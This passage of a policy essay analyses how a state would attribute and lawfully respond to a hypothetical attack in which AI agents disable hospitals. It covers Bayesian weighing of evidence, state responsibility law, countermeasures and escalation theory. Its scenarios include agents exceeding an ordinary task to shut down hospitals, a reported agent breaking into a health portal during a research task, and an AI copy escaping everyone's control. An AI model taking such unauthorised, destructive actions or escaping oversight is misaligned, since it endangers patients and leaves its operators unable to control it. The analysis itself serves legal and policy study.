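Few public accusations are as precise as the British one. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that the governments it studied stated a level of confidence or likelihood only a few times. Rid and Buchanan argue that acknowledging the limits of an analysis makes it more credible, and they quote Sherman Kent, a pioneer of American intelligence analysis, who wrote that estimating "is what you do when you do not know". Officials may still fear that admitting doubt will weaken the accusation.

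A single confidence figure for the whole attribution would mislead people. B might be 99 per cent sure which servers were used, 95 per cent sure which model was involved and only 40 per cent sure that A's government was responsible. If B announced "high confidence that the attack came from A", this would be true of the servers, but almost everyone would think it meant the government. B should publish a separate figure for each question and say plainly when it has no answer.

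### The hospital case in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change a probability. Analysts start with a prior for each explanation, which is how probable it seemed before the evidence arrived. They multiply each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Then they divide each product by the sum of all the products, so the results add up to 1. Each result is a posterior, the explanation's new probability.

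The numbers here are assumptions. Before looking at the evidence, B's analysts give A's government a probability of 0.30, a third state posing as A 0.15, criminals 0.25 and unintended agent action 0.30. The first evidence is that agents using a model from A and servers in A have disabled hospitals. The analysts think this would be fairly probable if A's government were responsible (0.6) or if a third state wanted to frame it (0.5). It would be less probable if agents had exceeded an ordinary task (0.4), and least probable if criminals were responsible (0.3), because they could have rented servers in many other countries.

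For A's government, the product is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. The four products add up to 0.45, so the probability that A's government is guilty is 0.18 / 0.45 = 0.40. The evidence has raised this probability from 0.30, but the government is still more likely to be innocent.

The developer then produces logs that show no human order to attack the hospitals. If the agents exceeded their instructions, such logs would be very probable (0.9). They would also be possible under each of the other three explanations (0.2 each), because someone who wanted the attack could have disguised the order as routine work. But if A's government could have doctored the logs, their probability given that it is guilty rises to 0.5.

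| Explanation | Prior | After the first evidence | After logs that B trusts | After logs that A could have doctored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's government | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Third state posing as A | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Criminals | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Unintended agent action | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Clean logs halve the probability that A's government is guilty if B trusts them, but barely change it if A could have doctored them. A guilty government wouldn't need to be a very capable forger to have a 0.5 chance of showing clean logs. Without tampering, its logs would be incriminating 80 per cent of the time, so it would need to doctor those successfully in only three cases out of eight to raise the chance of clean logs from 0.2 to 0.5.

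The logs make unintended agent action the most probable explanation whether or not B trusts them. If A could have doctored them, that explanation becomes more probable almost entirely because the third state and the criminals become less likely culprits. Under these assumptions, neither of those two could have tampered with the developer's records, so the logs are still useful evidence about them even if A might have altered the logs.

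The result depends heavily on the priors. Suppose one of B's ministers already distrusts A and starts with a probability of 0.60 that A's government was responsible, with the other three explanations reduced in proportion. The first evidence raises that probability to 0.70. Trusted logs then lower it to 0.48, but logs that A could have doctored leave it at 0.70. The minister and the analysts can all reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether A is probably guilty. They would do better to argue openly about their priors than to keep asking for more forensic reports.

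Analysts can also easily count evidence twice. A third state that wanted to frame A would choose servers and a model from A together, so the two count as a single clue. If the analysts entered them separately, with the likelihoods of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 each time, the probability of government guilt would reach 0.50 even though they had learned nothing new.

The four explanations also leave out some possibilities, such as one of A's own ministries running the agents and losing control of them. The harm would then be unintended, but A's government may still be answerable for it under the legal rules for attributing conduct to a state. B should therefore ask who operated the agents, even if it concludes from the logs that nobody ordered the attack.

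### Who could vouch for the evidence

The probability of government guilt differs by 18 percentage points depending on whether B trusts the logs. An independent investigator might give B reason to trust them, and people have proposed several international bodies for attributing cyberattacks. A 2014 paper from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested a council of states that would agree on who was responsible and settle the resulting disputes. Microsoft wanted a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

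Davis and colleagues propose a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations, who would investigate major attacks at the victim's request and publish their evidence. They would exclude governments because states often keep their evidence secret, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations. Microsoft paid for the study, which lists Microsoft and the Chinese company Huawei among the possible members.

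Rid and Buchanan give the best reason to doubt that this would work. They argue that only states have enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases need government intelligence, and say that the consortium should admit when it cannot reach a finding. But those cases would include many of the most important ones. For example, an intelligence service that ordered an attack on hospitals would probably have hidden the order from outside experts.

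Earlier international investigations suggest that outsiders can convince most of the world of who was responsible for an incident. Davis and colleagues cite the inquiries into the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010 and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Both published detailed technical evidence, and other governments generally found their conclusions credible despite denials from North Korea and Russia. But both inquiries had physical wreckage to examine. Evidence of an AI attack may exist only on computers in the suspect's country, and a consortium without legal powers could not make anyone hand it over.

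For AI incidents, it seems more promising to have an independent team check only whether a developer's logs are complete and genuine, and leave governments to decide who was guilty. This check wouldn't require secret intelligence. The team could read the logs without giving B a copy, which would protect any customer data in them and avoid revealing weaknesses in the model. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike and METR to review the Hugging Face incident, so at least one developer has accepted something similar. But both are American, and a rival government would want a say in choosing the reviewers. A and B would have to agree on the team before any incident, because each would reject the other's candidates during one.

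Even a team chosen in advance would need days, so the developer should preserve the evidence at once. In the first hour, it could send B a hash of the logs, a short code computed from their contents. Any later change to the logs would produce a different code, so the team could detect it. A guilty government could still alter the logs before the developer sent the hash, but it would have much less time. If this reduced its chance of successfully doctoring incriminating logs from three in eight to one in eight, the probability of its guilt given the logs would be 0.28 instead of 0.39.

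## What international law permits in reply

B can reply before it finishes attributing the attack, because international law allows some replies whoever ran the agents. It allows others only if A's government is responsible. Military force also requires harm grave enough to count as an armed attack. B's lawyers have to ask whether the hospital attack met that threshold, whether it was A's act, and whether A failed to stop it.

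The United Nations Charter governs the use of force. The main text on the other questions is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. It is not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on it heavily. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies both sets of rules to cyber operations but is not binding. Work on a third edition began in 2021. These texts were not written with AI agents in mind, but the UN General Assembly declared in 2024 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle.

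### When harm amounts to an armed attack

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other and allows a victim to use force in self-defence only after an armed attack. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice (1986) held that only the gravest forms of force are armed attacks, and that their "scale and effects" distinguish them from a mere frontier incident. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to use force in return.

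The Tallinn Manual applies the same test to cyber operations, so the weapon does not matter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of AI-enabled software that crashes aeroplanes by attacking air traffic control. This is a use of force because it physically harms people. A growing number of states would also count an operation that only stops computers from working, if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Norway and a few others would include widespread economic damage. Buchan considers this too broad because the rule is meant to prevent violence.

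No rule sets how many deaths make an incident an armed attack. The International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003) suggests that the threshold is fairly high. In 1987 and 1988, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, and the United States claimed self-defence. It justified the first attack by citing a missile that had injured six people on a tanker flying the American flag, mines that had hit other ships, and shots allegedly fired at American helicopters. The court held that even if Iran had done all of this, the incidents together would not have been an armed attack. But it did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could be enough, so one event with few casualties may qualify.

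In practice, governments first judge for themselves whether an incident is an armed attack. Diaz's *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* reports that NATO treats this as a political decision every time, and that Norway has said publicly that it can consider an attack on its critical infrastructure an armed attack. B could issue a similar statement about its hospitals. The statement would not bind a court, but A would know that B could treat an attack on them as an armed attack.

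### When the act is the state's

Lawyers also speak of attribution, but they mean something narrower than investigators do. They ask whether the law treats a person's conduct as the act of a state. Four of the Articles on State Responsibility cover most cases:

- Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as a ministry, an army or an intelligence service.
- Article 5 covers other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company authorised to run part of a country's cyber defences.
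- Article 8 covers private people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran became responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in this way, after its leaders approved what the militants had done and kept it going.

Article 8 is the hardest to satisfy. The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but the court asked whether it had "effective control" of the operations in question. As Nayak and colleagues point out, financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole did not meet that test. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of "overall control", but the International Law Commission kept the stricter one. If A's government paid a criminal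 gang, gave it an AI model and suggested hospitals as targets, A might therefore be responsible only for the help it gave and not for the attack itself, as the United States was for its help to the contras.

Article 11 also applies to what A writes to B. A does not adopt the attack by confirming that the servers are on its territory. B has a much better case that A has adopted it if A's president declares that B's hospitals got what they deserved and refuses to stop the agents.

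### Harm by an agent that no official ordered

Suppose one of A's ministries sends agents to copy files from B's health service, and the agents shut down hospitals instead. Nayak and colleagues would treat this as A's act. The ministry is a state organ, and Article 4 does not distinguish between steps carried out by a person and those carried out by a machine. Article 7 supports them, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

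The treaty that Nayak and colleagues propose would be more lenient. It would excuse a state if its system had scored high enough on their measure of human control and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. This exception seems hard to justify, since a state must answer for a soldier who disobeys orders.

Even if the act is A's, A may not have broken the ban on force. Most writers think a state breaches the ban only by using force intentionally, and those who have examined the point closely generally require hostile intent towards the injured state. On their view, A did not use unlawful force because it meant only to spy, although it may have breached other rules, such as respect for B's sovereignty.

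Buchan disagrees, and would ask whether a reasonable state in A's position would have foreseen the harm. A state is responsible for the damage if its surveillance drone crashes in a storm that forecasters had predicted, but not if freak weather brings the drone down. A state that plants a virus in a sealed network, however, should foresee that the virus may escape, even if it took reasonable steps to contain it.

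Governments have started to take positions on how closely a cyber operation must be linked to its effects. The United States asks whether the operation "proximately" results in them, and Norway asks how directly it caused them. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union also consider whether the effects were foreseeable. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) gives a practical reason to focus on effects, since the opacity of AI systems can make a mental state impossible to establish.

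The Oil Platforms judgment gives some support to the view that an armed attack must be intentional. When the court considered whether the United States had suffered an armed attack, it noted that nobody had shown that the mines were aimed specifically at American ships. It may be sensible to treat liability for damage separately from the right to use force in reply. A state would then have to pay for the damage when its AI agents foreseeably run out of control, but the victim would not have a right to respond to an accident with force.

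Buchan also considers software that a state builds to steal data but that autonomously deletes the data or shuts down networks. Buchan did not think technology had reached this stage. The agent that broke into the Australian health portal in June 2026 had been given an ordinary research task, so AI is now at least close to that stage. After the incidents of that summer, a government that deploys agents will struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

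If a company in A ran the agents for its own purposes, the attack is a private act, and A's government is responsible only for what it did or failed to do itself. Most of the 2026 incidents were of this kind, but lawyers who work on AI give them the least attention. Buchan writes about systems that states deploy, and the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which experts are still writing, is about war.

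The debates around that manual are still useful. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a November 2025 workshop where some participants thought that AI changes cyber operations only in degree and that existing law is generally sufficient. Others wanted to keep the question open because AI is developing quickly. The Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026), on a second workshop held in Singapore in April 2026, warns that AI shortens the time between observation and action so much that it strains a law built on deliberation, attribution and human judgement.

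Attribution would be harder still if the AI had escaped everyone's control. Article 8 covers persons and groups of persons, and an AI agent is neither. If nobody deployed or directed the copy that attacked the hospitals, the Articles do not clearly attribute its conduct to anyone. B could complain only about what people had done before the escape or failed to do after it.

### When a state fails to stop the harm

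A state can also breach international law by letting someone else cause harm from its territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The court did not find that Albania had laid them. The ruling rests on a duty called due diligence, which the Tallinn Manual applies to cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state. A government that knows of such an operation must take feasible steps to end it, but it is not in breach if those steps fail.

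B would have to show that the attack came from A, that A knew and could have acted, and that A did too little. B would not need to know who ran the agents. If A received a list of servers at 04:10 and left them running for two days, this omission would be A's own wrongful act, even if the operator was a teenager in a third country.

Governments disagree about whether the duty exists in cyberspace, which is a problem for B. France, Germany and the Netherlands have accepted it. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice that would support a general duty, and Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. Many governments have not taken a position on how international law applies to cyber activities, and the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* describes a handbook meant to help them write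 one.

King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility* raises the further difficulty that machine-learning models often work as "black boxes". This matters if the duty requires A to predict what a model will do, but much less once the attack has begun, since nobody needs to understand a model to switch off its servers. A and B could also avoid the general dispute by promising each other to disconnect attacking servers within a fixed time. Breaking that promise would be a breach whatever the wider law requires.

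### The conditions for each reply

Retorsion and a plea of necessity do not depend on proving who was responsible. Countermeasures and self-defence do.

| Reply | Example | Conditions | Proportionality | Must B prove that A is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Expel diplomats or end voluntary aid | The step breaks no obligation that B owes A | No legal test | No |
| Necessity | Disable the attacking servers in A | It is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril; it does not seriously impair an essential interest of A or of others; B did not contribute to the danger | Only what is strictly necessary | No |
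| Countermeasure | Freeze A's state assets | A has committed a wrongful act; B demands that A comply, gives notice and offers to negotiate; B uses no force | Commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the act and the rights at stake | Yes, for the attack or for failing to stop it |
| Self-defence | Destroy the unit that launched the attack | An armed attack has occurred; force is necessary; B reports to the UN Security Council | Proportional to the armed attack and to what is needed to respond | Yes, under the Oil Platforms judgment |

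Retorsion carries the least legal risk, but B has to check its treaties first. The International Law Commission (2001), in its commentary on countermeasures, lists embargoes among the possible acts of retorsion. But in the Nicaragua case, the court found that the American trade embargo against Nicaragua had breached the two countries' treaty of friendship and commerce. The court did not accept that such a treaty forbids every unfriendly act, so B could still recall its ambassador from a treaty partner.

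Necessity excuses an act that would otherwise be unlawful, even when the state it harms did nothing wrong. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967. After other remedies had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. According to the commentary, a plea of necessity will rarely succeed. The commentary also leaves open whether the state that acts must compensate others for their losses, so B may have to pay for the losses it causes if it disables a cloud company's servers.

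B may not use countermeasures as punishment. Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and B must end them once A has stopped the breach and made reparation. In urgent cases B can act without giving notice or offering to negotiate, but it must still demand that A comply. B may respond in a different field from the one in which A broke the law, although a closely related measure is more likely to be proportionate.

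B also has to aim its countermeasure at A alone. If B disables a data centre in A that holds a fourth country's tax records, the countermeasure does not excuse any breach of B's duties towards that country. B's allies can safely join it in retorsion, but taking countermeasures is legally riskier for them, because the Commission calls the practice of countermeasures by states that were not injured "embryonic".

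The requirement that self-defence be necessary is separate from the plea of necessity. In the Oil Platforms case, the court doubted that the American attacks on the platforms were necessary, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity there and had hit one platform as a "target of opportunity". The court thought the first attack might have been proportionate if the missile strike that prompted it had been an armed attack by Iran. It found the second disproportionate. That attack was part of a larger operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, in response to a mine, laid by "an unidentified agency", that had badly damaged one American warship but killed no one.

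Some states, including the United States, also claim a right to use force against a non-state group on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Other states and many scholars reject this. The claim would be hard to make against a government that is already shutting down the servers.

### Who bears the risk of error

If B freezes A's assets and A turns out to be innocent, B has broken the law. According to the International Law Commission, a state that takes countermeasures acts "at its peril" when it judges for itself that another state has done wrong. The standard is objective, so B's sincere belief would not excuse it. If B pleads necessity instead, it can be wrong about the culprit, but it must be right that the danger was grave and imminent and that it had no other way to respond. The Commission's commentary accepts some uncertainty about what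 would have happened next, if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the danger.

The same caution applies to the use of force. Iran denied firing a missile that hit a tanker and suggested that Iraq had fired it. The International Court of Justice (2003) said that it did not have to decide which country was responsible. The United States had the burden of proof, and its claim of self-defence would fail if there was not enough evidence that Iran had fired the missile.

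The United States presented satellite pictures of alleged missile sites, an expert's statement based on fragments of other missiles, and the testimony of a Kuwaiti officer who said he had seen the missile pass overhead. The court found the pictures too unclear. The officer had testified ten years after the event, and the Arabic version of his statement did not give the missile's direction. The United States also cited shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran, but the court did not know what their claims were based on. It warned that many reports may derive from a single source, in which case they have no more evidential value than that source. The same would apply to B's evidence if a hundred newspapers repeated one security company's accusation.

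The court did not say how strong the evidence has to be. Higgins (2003) criticised this omission in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, and *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds that a 2005 judgment on the war between Congo and Uganda left the standard unclear again. In the earlier calculation, the probability that A's government was guilty was 0.39 if A could have doctored the logs, which would not meet even a "more likely than not" standard. The minister who distrusted A from the start reached 0.70, which would meet that standard but probably not the stricter ones that courts use for very serious accusations.

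Making the victim prove its case favours attackers who hide well, and B may have secret evidence that it cannot show a judge. But the opposite rule would let any government bomb a rival on suspicion. Courts rarely hear such cases, and the Oil Platforms judgment came sixteen years after the first American attack. B would mainly have to convince other governments, because it would need their support long before any trial.

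### The hospital case under the law

The attack was probably a use of force if a state was behind it and the outage caused the three deaths. It is less clear that it was an armed attack, and each side's lawyers could make a respectable argument. B's lawyers could point out that the harm was greater than that to the tanker in 1987 and that the agents struck 40 hospitals at once. A's lawyers could reply that B recovered within nine hours.

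B's rights against A also depend on who ran the agents.

| Who ran the agents | Whose act it was | What B may do to A beyond retorsion |
|---|---|---|
| A's intelligence service, under orders | A's | Countermeasures; force only if this was an armed attack and force is still necessary |
| A ministry in A that lost control | A's, though writers dispute whether it was unlawful force | Probably countermeasures; force would be very hard to justify |
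| A company in A that lost control | Private | Countermeasures only if A failed in a duty to stop it |
| Criminals who rented servers in A | Private, unless A directed or controlled them | The same |
| A third state posing as A | The third state's | The same against A; countermeasures against the third state once B can prove its role |

The plea of necessity is available in every row, but only during the few hours of the attack. Suppose B's cyber command offers at 05:15 to disable the servers. Patients' lives are clearly an essential interest, and the danger is grave and imminent. But A wrote at 05:00 that the cloud company expected to finish cutting off the agents by 06:30, and that A's own hospitals may use some of the same machines. B would have to show that its patients could not wait 75 minutes, and that disabling the servers would not endanger patients in A. If the agents are still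 attacking at 07:00 and A has stopped answering, B's case becomes much stronger.

A's conduct also affects whether B can accuse it of failing to exercise due diligence. If A disconnects the servers less than two and a half hours after learning of them, it has probably done enough, even if the hospitals need the rest of the morning to recover. But if A deletes the servers' records or refuses to investigate, B can at least ask whether A is protecting the operator.

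On the second day, B can lawfully expel diplomats, suspend voluntary cooperation and demand an explanation and compensation. It can also prepare countermeasures. But B should not yet use them on the ground that A ordered the attack, because the probability that A's government did it is 0.39. If B froze A's assets and later learned that a third state had framed A, B would have given the third state what it wanted and would owe A reparation for its own wrongful act.

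## Matching responses to severity

After B's lawyers list the lawful responses to the hospital attack, its ministers still have to decide which one fits the harm and what to do if A ignores it. A response ladder lets a government decide much of this before a crisis. Both the idea and the best arguments against relying on it come from nuclear strategy.

### Kahn's rungs and Schelling's limits

In 1960 Herman Kahn wrote about escalation as though nobody could control it. Two years later, the Cuban Missile Crisis suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, that is why Kahn devised his escalation ladder. It has 44 rungs in seven groups. The lowest three rungs, called "Subcrisis Manoeuvring", are moves such as diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. More than half of the rungs involve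 some use of nuclear weapons.

Kahn called his ladder a convenient list of options, in a passage that the Hudson Institute quotes, and did not expect anyone to climb it rung by rung. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes that he warned against treating it as a rigid template. He also thought that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by increasing its efforts if the other side did not do the same. A government therefore holds back mostly because it fears the other side's reaction, and less because of the step's own drawbacks. Anyone who writes a ladder for AI incidents should record the rival's likely reaction beside each response.

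The word "firebreak" also comes from this period. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, used it for the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Kahn agreed that no other line in a war was as clear or as easily understood. He expected two or three uses of nuclear weapons to weaken the line badly, and thought states could seldom restore a convention they had broken. American presidents since Kennedy have tried to make the taboo on nuclear use permanent, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks* (2013).

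In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains why some limits in war hold and others don't. Enemies in a limited war rarely negotiate its limits openly, so each has to guess which limits the other will observe. Schelling proposes a test in which several people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, without consulting one another, and win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicts that people who choose a simple limit, such as no use at all, will find others who agree, while those who choose a weapon size or a number of miles will find few or none.

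"No attacks on hospitals" would probably pass this test, but "no attack that disables more than 25 hospitals for over four hours" would fail it. A severity scale is full of numerical limits like this. They work well enough for deciding whom to alert, because both governments can agree on the numbers in writing, but they are much less likely to restrain anyone in a crisis the agreement did not foresee.

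Schelling thought that tradition gave a limit its authority. He argued that a country that used nuclear weapons in a small war should worry at least as much about the precedent as about what it was fighting for. Governments have little tradition of responding to AI incidents, so the first few responses will create one. B's reply to the hospital attack will therefore affect what other governments regard as normal next time.

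He also described threats that leave something to chance. Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows. But if he starts rocking the boat, the companion may well pick up the oars. A limited military step can work the same way, by raising the risk of a larger war that neither side would choose. Every rung then brings both direct damage and a greater chance of losing control. If a government takes such a risk and nothing happens, that one outcome does not show that the risk was small.

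In an AI incident, A may be unable to do what B demands, because A's government may not control the AI agents. Schelling considered an opponent who has lost control of his human agents or allies. He recommended threatening a moderate risk, because such a threat may still deter whatever the opponent does control and does not commit the threatener to disaster if the opponent cannot comply.

### When the rival sees a different ladder

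A ladder has a fixed order, but two rivals may disagree about which of two steps is worse. *Dangerous Thresholds* asks whether bombing a city with ordinary explosives is more escalatory than using poison gas against a military target, and whether trying to kill a country's leader is more provocative than insulting its religion. It concludes that such questions are hard to answer and often unimportant.

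The amount of harm an action causes does not determine how escalatory it seems, either. The first firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused far more death and damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet American and Japanese leaders both saw Hiroshima as the beginning of a new phase of the war. North Vietnam used Laos and Cambodia extensively before American forces launched major operations there, but it was the American operations that people widely regarded as a significant escalation. Even allies can disagree about what is escalatory. During NATO's Bosnian campaign of 1995, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters because it thought them highly escalatory, while American commanders saw little political difference between dropping 2,000-pound bombs from an F-117 and from an F-16.

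Mazarr and colleagues conclude that nobody can reduce the risk of escalation to a single number, but their 15 questions are a useful check on each rung. These include whether a step threatens the rival's leadership or command systems, whether it would kill people, and whether it suggests that the state taking it is less willing to compromise. A step that looks moderate on B's ladder may do badly on several of these questions. If B disables a cloud company's servers that a ministry in A also uses for military communications, A will worry about its ability to command its forces as well as the loss of the servers.

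Bernard Brodie, another nuclear strategist, thought that lines received too much attention. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, he complains that believers in the firebreak neglect the enemy's intentions. He argues that a government should decide whether to use nuclear weapons by judging the enemy's hopes and fears, and never automatically because someone has crossed a barrier. This is a good reason not to tie any response automatically to a severity level. But in an AI incident, a government knows least about the other side's intentions, so it needs a default to start from, which its ministers can overrule.

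Having no response ladder is also dangerous. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes an "escalation dilemma", in which a state without a proportionate response must either leave an attack unanswered or respond too strongly. If B has prepared only a protest and a missile strike, its cabinet will face that choice on the first morning. The responses between those two need the most preparation.

Rivals can also tell each other roughly where their lines are. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons, and this clear warning deterred him. But an opponent who knows exactly where a response begins can stay just below that point. B could reasonably publish its lowest rungs, to reassure people, and its firebreaks, to restrain them, while keeping the order of the steps in between private.

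### Do cyber operations escalate?

Most steps on a ladder for AI incidents will follow some kind of computer intrusion, so it matters how often intrusions lead to war. The record is fairly reassuring. According to an adaptation for the Atlantic Council of a 2020 article by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, cyber conflict had not yet led to a conventional armed attack when they studied it.

Erica Lonergan, who then published as Borghard, and Shawn Lonergan explained this in a 2019 article by arguing that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation (summarised in Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, 2025). A state that wants to hit back may have no suitable way into the rival's systems at that moment, and even if it does, the effects are uncertain and usually limited. Once it uses that way in, the rival can close the gap, and the spies who relied on it lose their access. Because most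 cyberattacks do limited damage, governments also rarely answer them with bombs. Cyberattacks played little part in the early fighting after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Lonergan (2022) wrote in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that this should have surprised nobody.

In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Jervis accept much of this for quiet times, when they see cyber conflict as a way for rivals to release pressure. They expect the opposite in an acute crisis. Cyber capabilities work best in a surprise attack, so leaders who think war is coming anyway will be tempted to use them early. A cyberattack that was supposed to be an alternative to war could then start or hasten one.

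*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes another route to war. A state planning a major cyberattack has to break into the target's systems beforehand, and the victim can hardly distinguish this from spying. In a crisis between the United States and China, the side that finds the intruder might use force before the expected attack. An AI agent that strayed into a power company's network during a test would look just as threatening.

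The two camps are mostly describing different situations. The evidence that cyber operations do not escalate comes largely from peacetime competition, and another article for the Atlantic Council finds no empirical evidence that the same holds in a militarised crisis. Past cases suggest that B would protest and investigate if the hospital attack came in an ordinary week, but there are few precedents for how B would respond if it came while A's navy was blockading one of B's allies.

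The hospital attack is also worse than most of the incidents in the reassuring record. In War on the Rocks, Healey and Singh (2025) suggest that deterrence and tacit bargaining have kept cyber operations below a certain level, partly because states fear retaliation for operations that turn deadly. Three deaths in one night would probably exceed that level, even if no one intended them.

### What volume and speed may change

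AI weakens several of the Lonergans' reasons for not worrying about escalation. A state with capable agents may no longer need months to find a way into a target, and losing one way in matters less if agents can quickly find another. A single operation can also do more, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

Speed is harder to judge. Lohn reviews 48 features that scholars attribute to cyber conflict. One is that it moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels, where officials have time to think. Generous and colleagues expect powerful AI to let governments make decisions in real time. That would help a government stop an attack, but it would also let it retaliate before its rival had time to explain. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary, and finds that AI will strengthen some parts of offence and defence and weaken others.

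More agents will probably also mean more accidents. Schelling's model of surprise attack shows how accidents could affect two states that would both prefer peace. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 1. If only one attacks, it gets *h* and its victim gets –*h*. If both attack, each gets 0. A state that has decided to hold back may still attack with probability *P*, perhaps by mistake, and its rival knows this.

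A state that holds back can therefore expect (1 – *P*) – *Ph*, and a state that attacks can expect (1 – *P*)*h*. Holding back is better as long as *P* is less than 1 – *h*. If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace (*h* = 0.5), the chance of accidental attack must be below 50 per cent. If it is worth nine-tenths as much (*h* = 0.9), the chance must be below 10 per cent.

In this model, neither side attacks on purpose because of accidents until the limit is passed, and then both attack at once. The danger does not multiply gradually through each side's fear of the other's fear, as Schelling had wondered it might. A long run of harmless AI accidents is therefore weak evidence that the next increase in their number will also be harmless.

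The model is very simple, and real governments know neither *P* nor *h*, but it suggests two remedies. Developers can lower *P* by containing their agents, and governments can lower *h* by making surprise attacks less rewarding, for instance by keeping hospitals able to work without their networks. A state may even benefit if its rival can see that it is less able to launch a surprise attack, since the rival then has less reason to strike first.

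### The European toolbox and Feakin's three variables

Governments have already written lists of possible responses to cyberattacks. The European Union adopted its list, the cyber diplomacy toolbox, in 2017. The tools fall into five groups: preventive measures such as training and confidence-building, cooperation with other governments, diplomatic statements and protests, sanctions, and support for member states' own lawful responses. The EU can use many of them early because they do not require it to name a culprit.

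Sanctions are much slower. In 2019 the EU gave itself the power to freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for cyberattacks and to ban them from travelling to Europe. It first used this power in July 2020, against six people and three organisations, over attacks that included WannaCry, the malware that had disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. All member states must agree before the EU imposes sanctions, and each decides for itself whom to blame. The delay gave investigators time, but a response three years later cannot calm a crisis.

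In his guide for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Feakin asks policymakers to consider three variables: how confident their intelligence agencies are about who was responsible, how the incident affected infrastructure, society, the economy and national interests, and which diplomatic, economic and military tools are available. He then matches responses to harm, suggesting a public denunciation for a defaced website. Manipulating or destroying data could justify a formal protest. If the economy suffers, a government could expel diplomats or use financial restrictions and international sanctions. If the incident causes physical damage, it could consider military options, from moving forces to attacking.

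Feakin's scale does not support a military response to the hospital case, even though it places loss of life at the far end, beside military action. He designed the scale for state-sponsored attacks, and recommends police work against criminals. He also says that weak attribution should limit the response even to a severe attack. But he does not cover a company that loses control of its agents, and none of his tools involves the developer.

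Feakin gives more practical advice on preparation. He recommends that governments ask the operators of critical infrastructure which incidents would hurt them most, and work out in advance how each response could harm their own diplomacy, military position and intelligence gathering. He is sceptical of replying in kind, because a cyber operation against a particular target may take years to prepare, and conducting it openly may prevent the same method from being used again. He also notes that expelling diplomats over a minor violation of sovereignty seems proportionate only because states have done it for decades. Responses to AI incidents have no such history, so B would have to explain why it considers its reply proportionate.

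### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

The best-known ladder in AI policy concerns a different problem, which is how a state would respond if a rival seemed close to dominating the world through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, expect the state to sabotage the rival's project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

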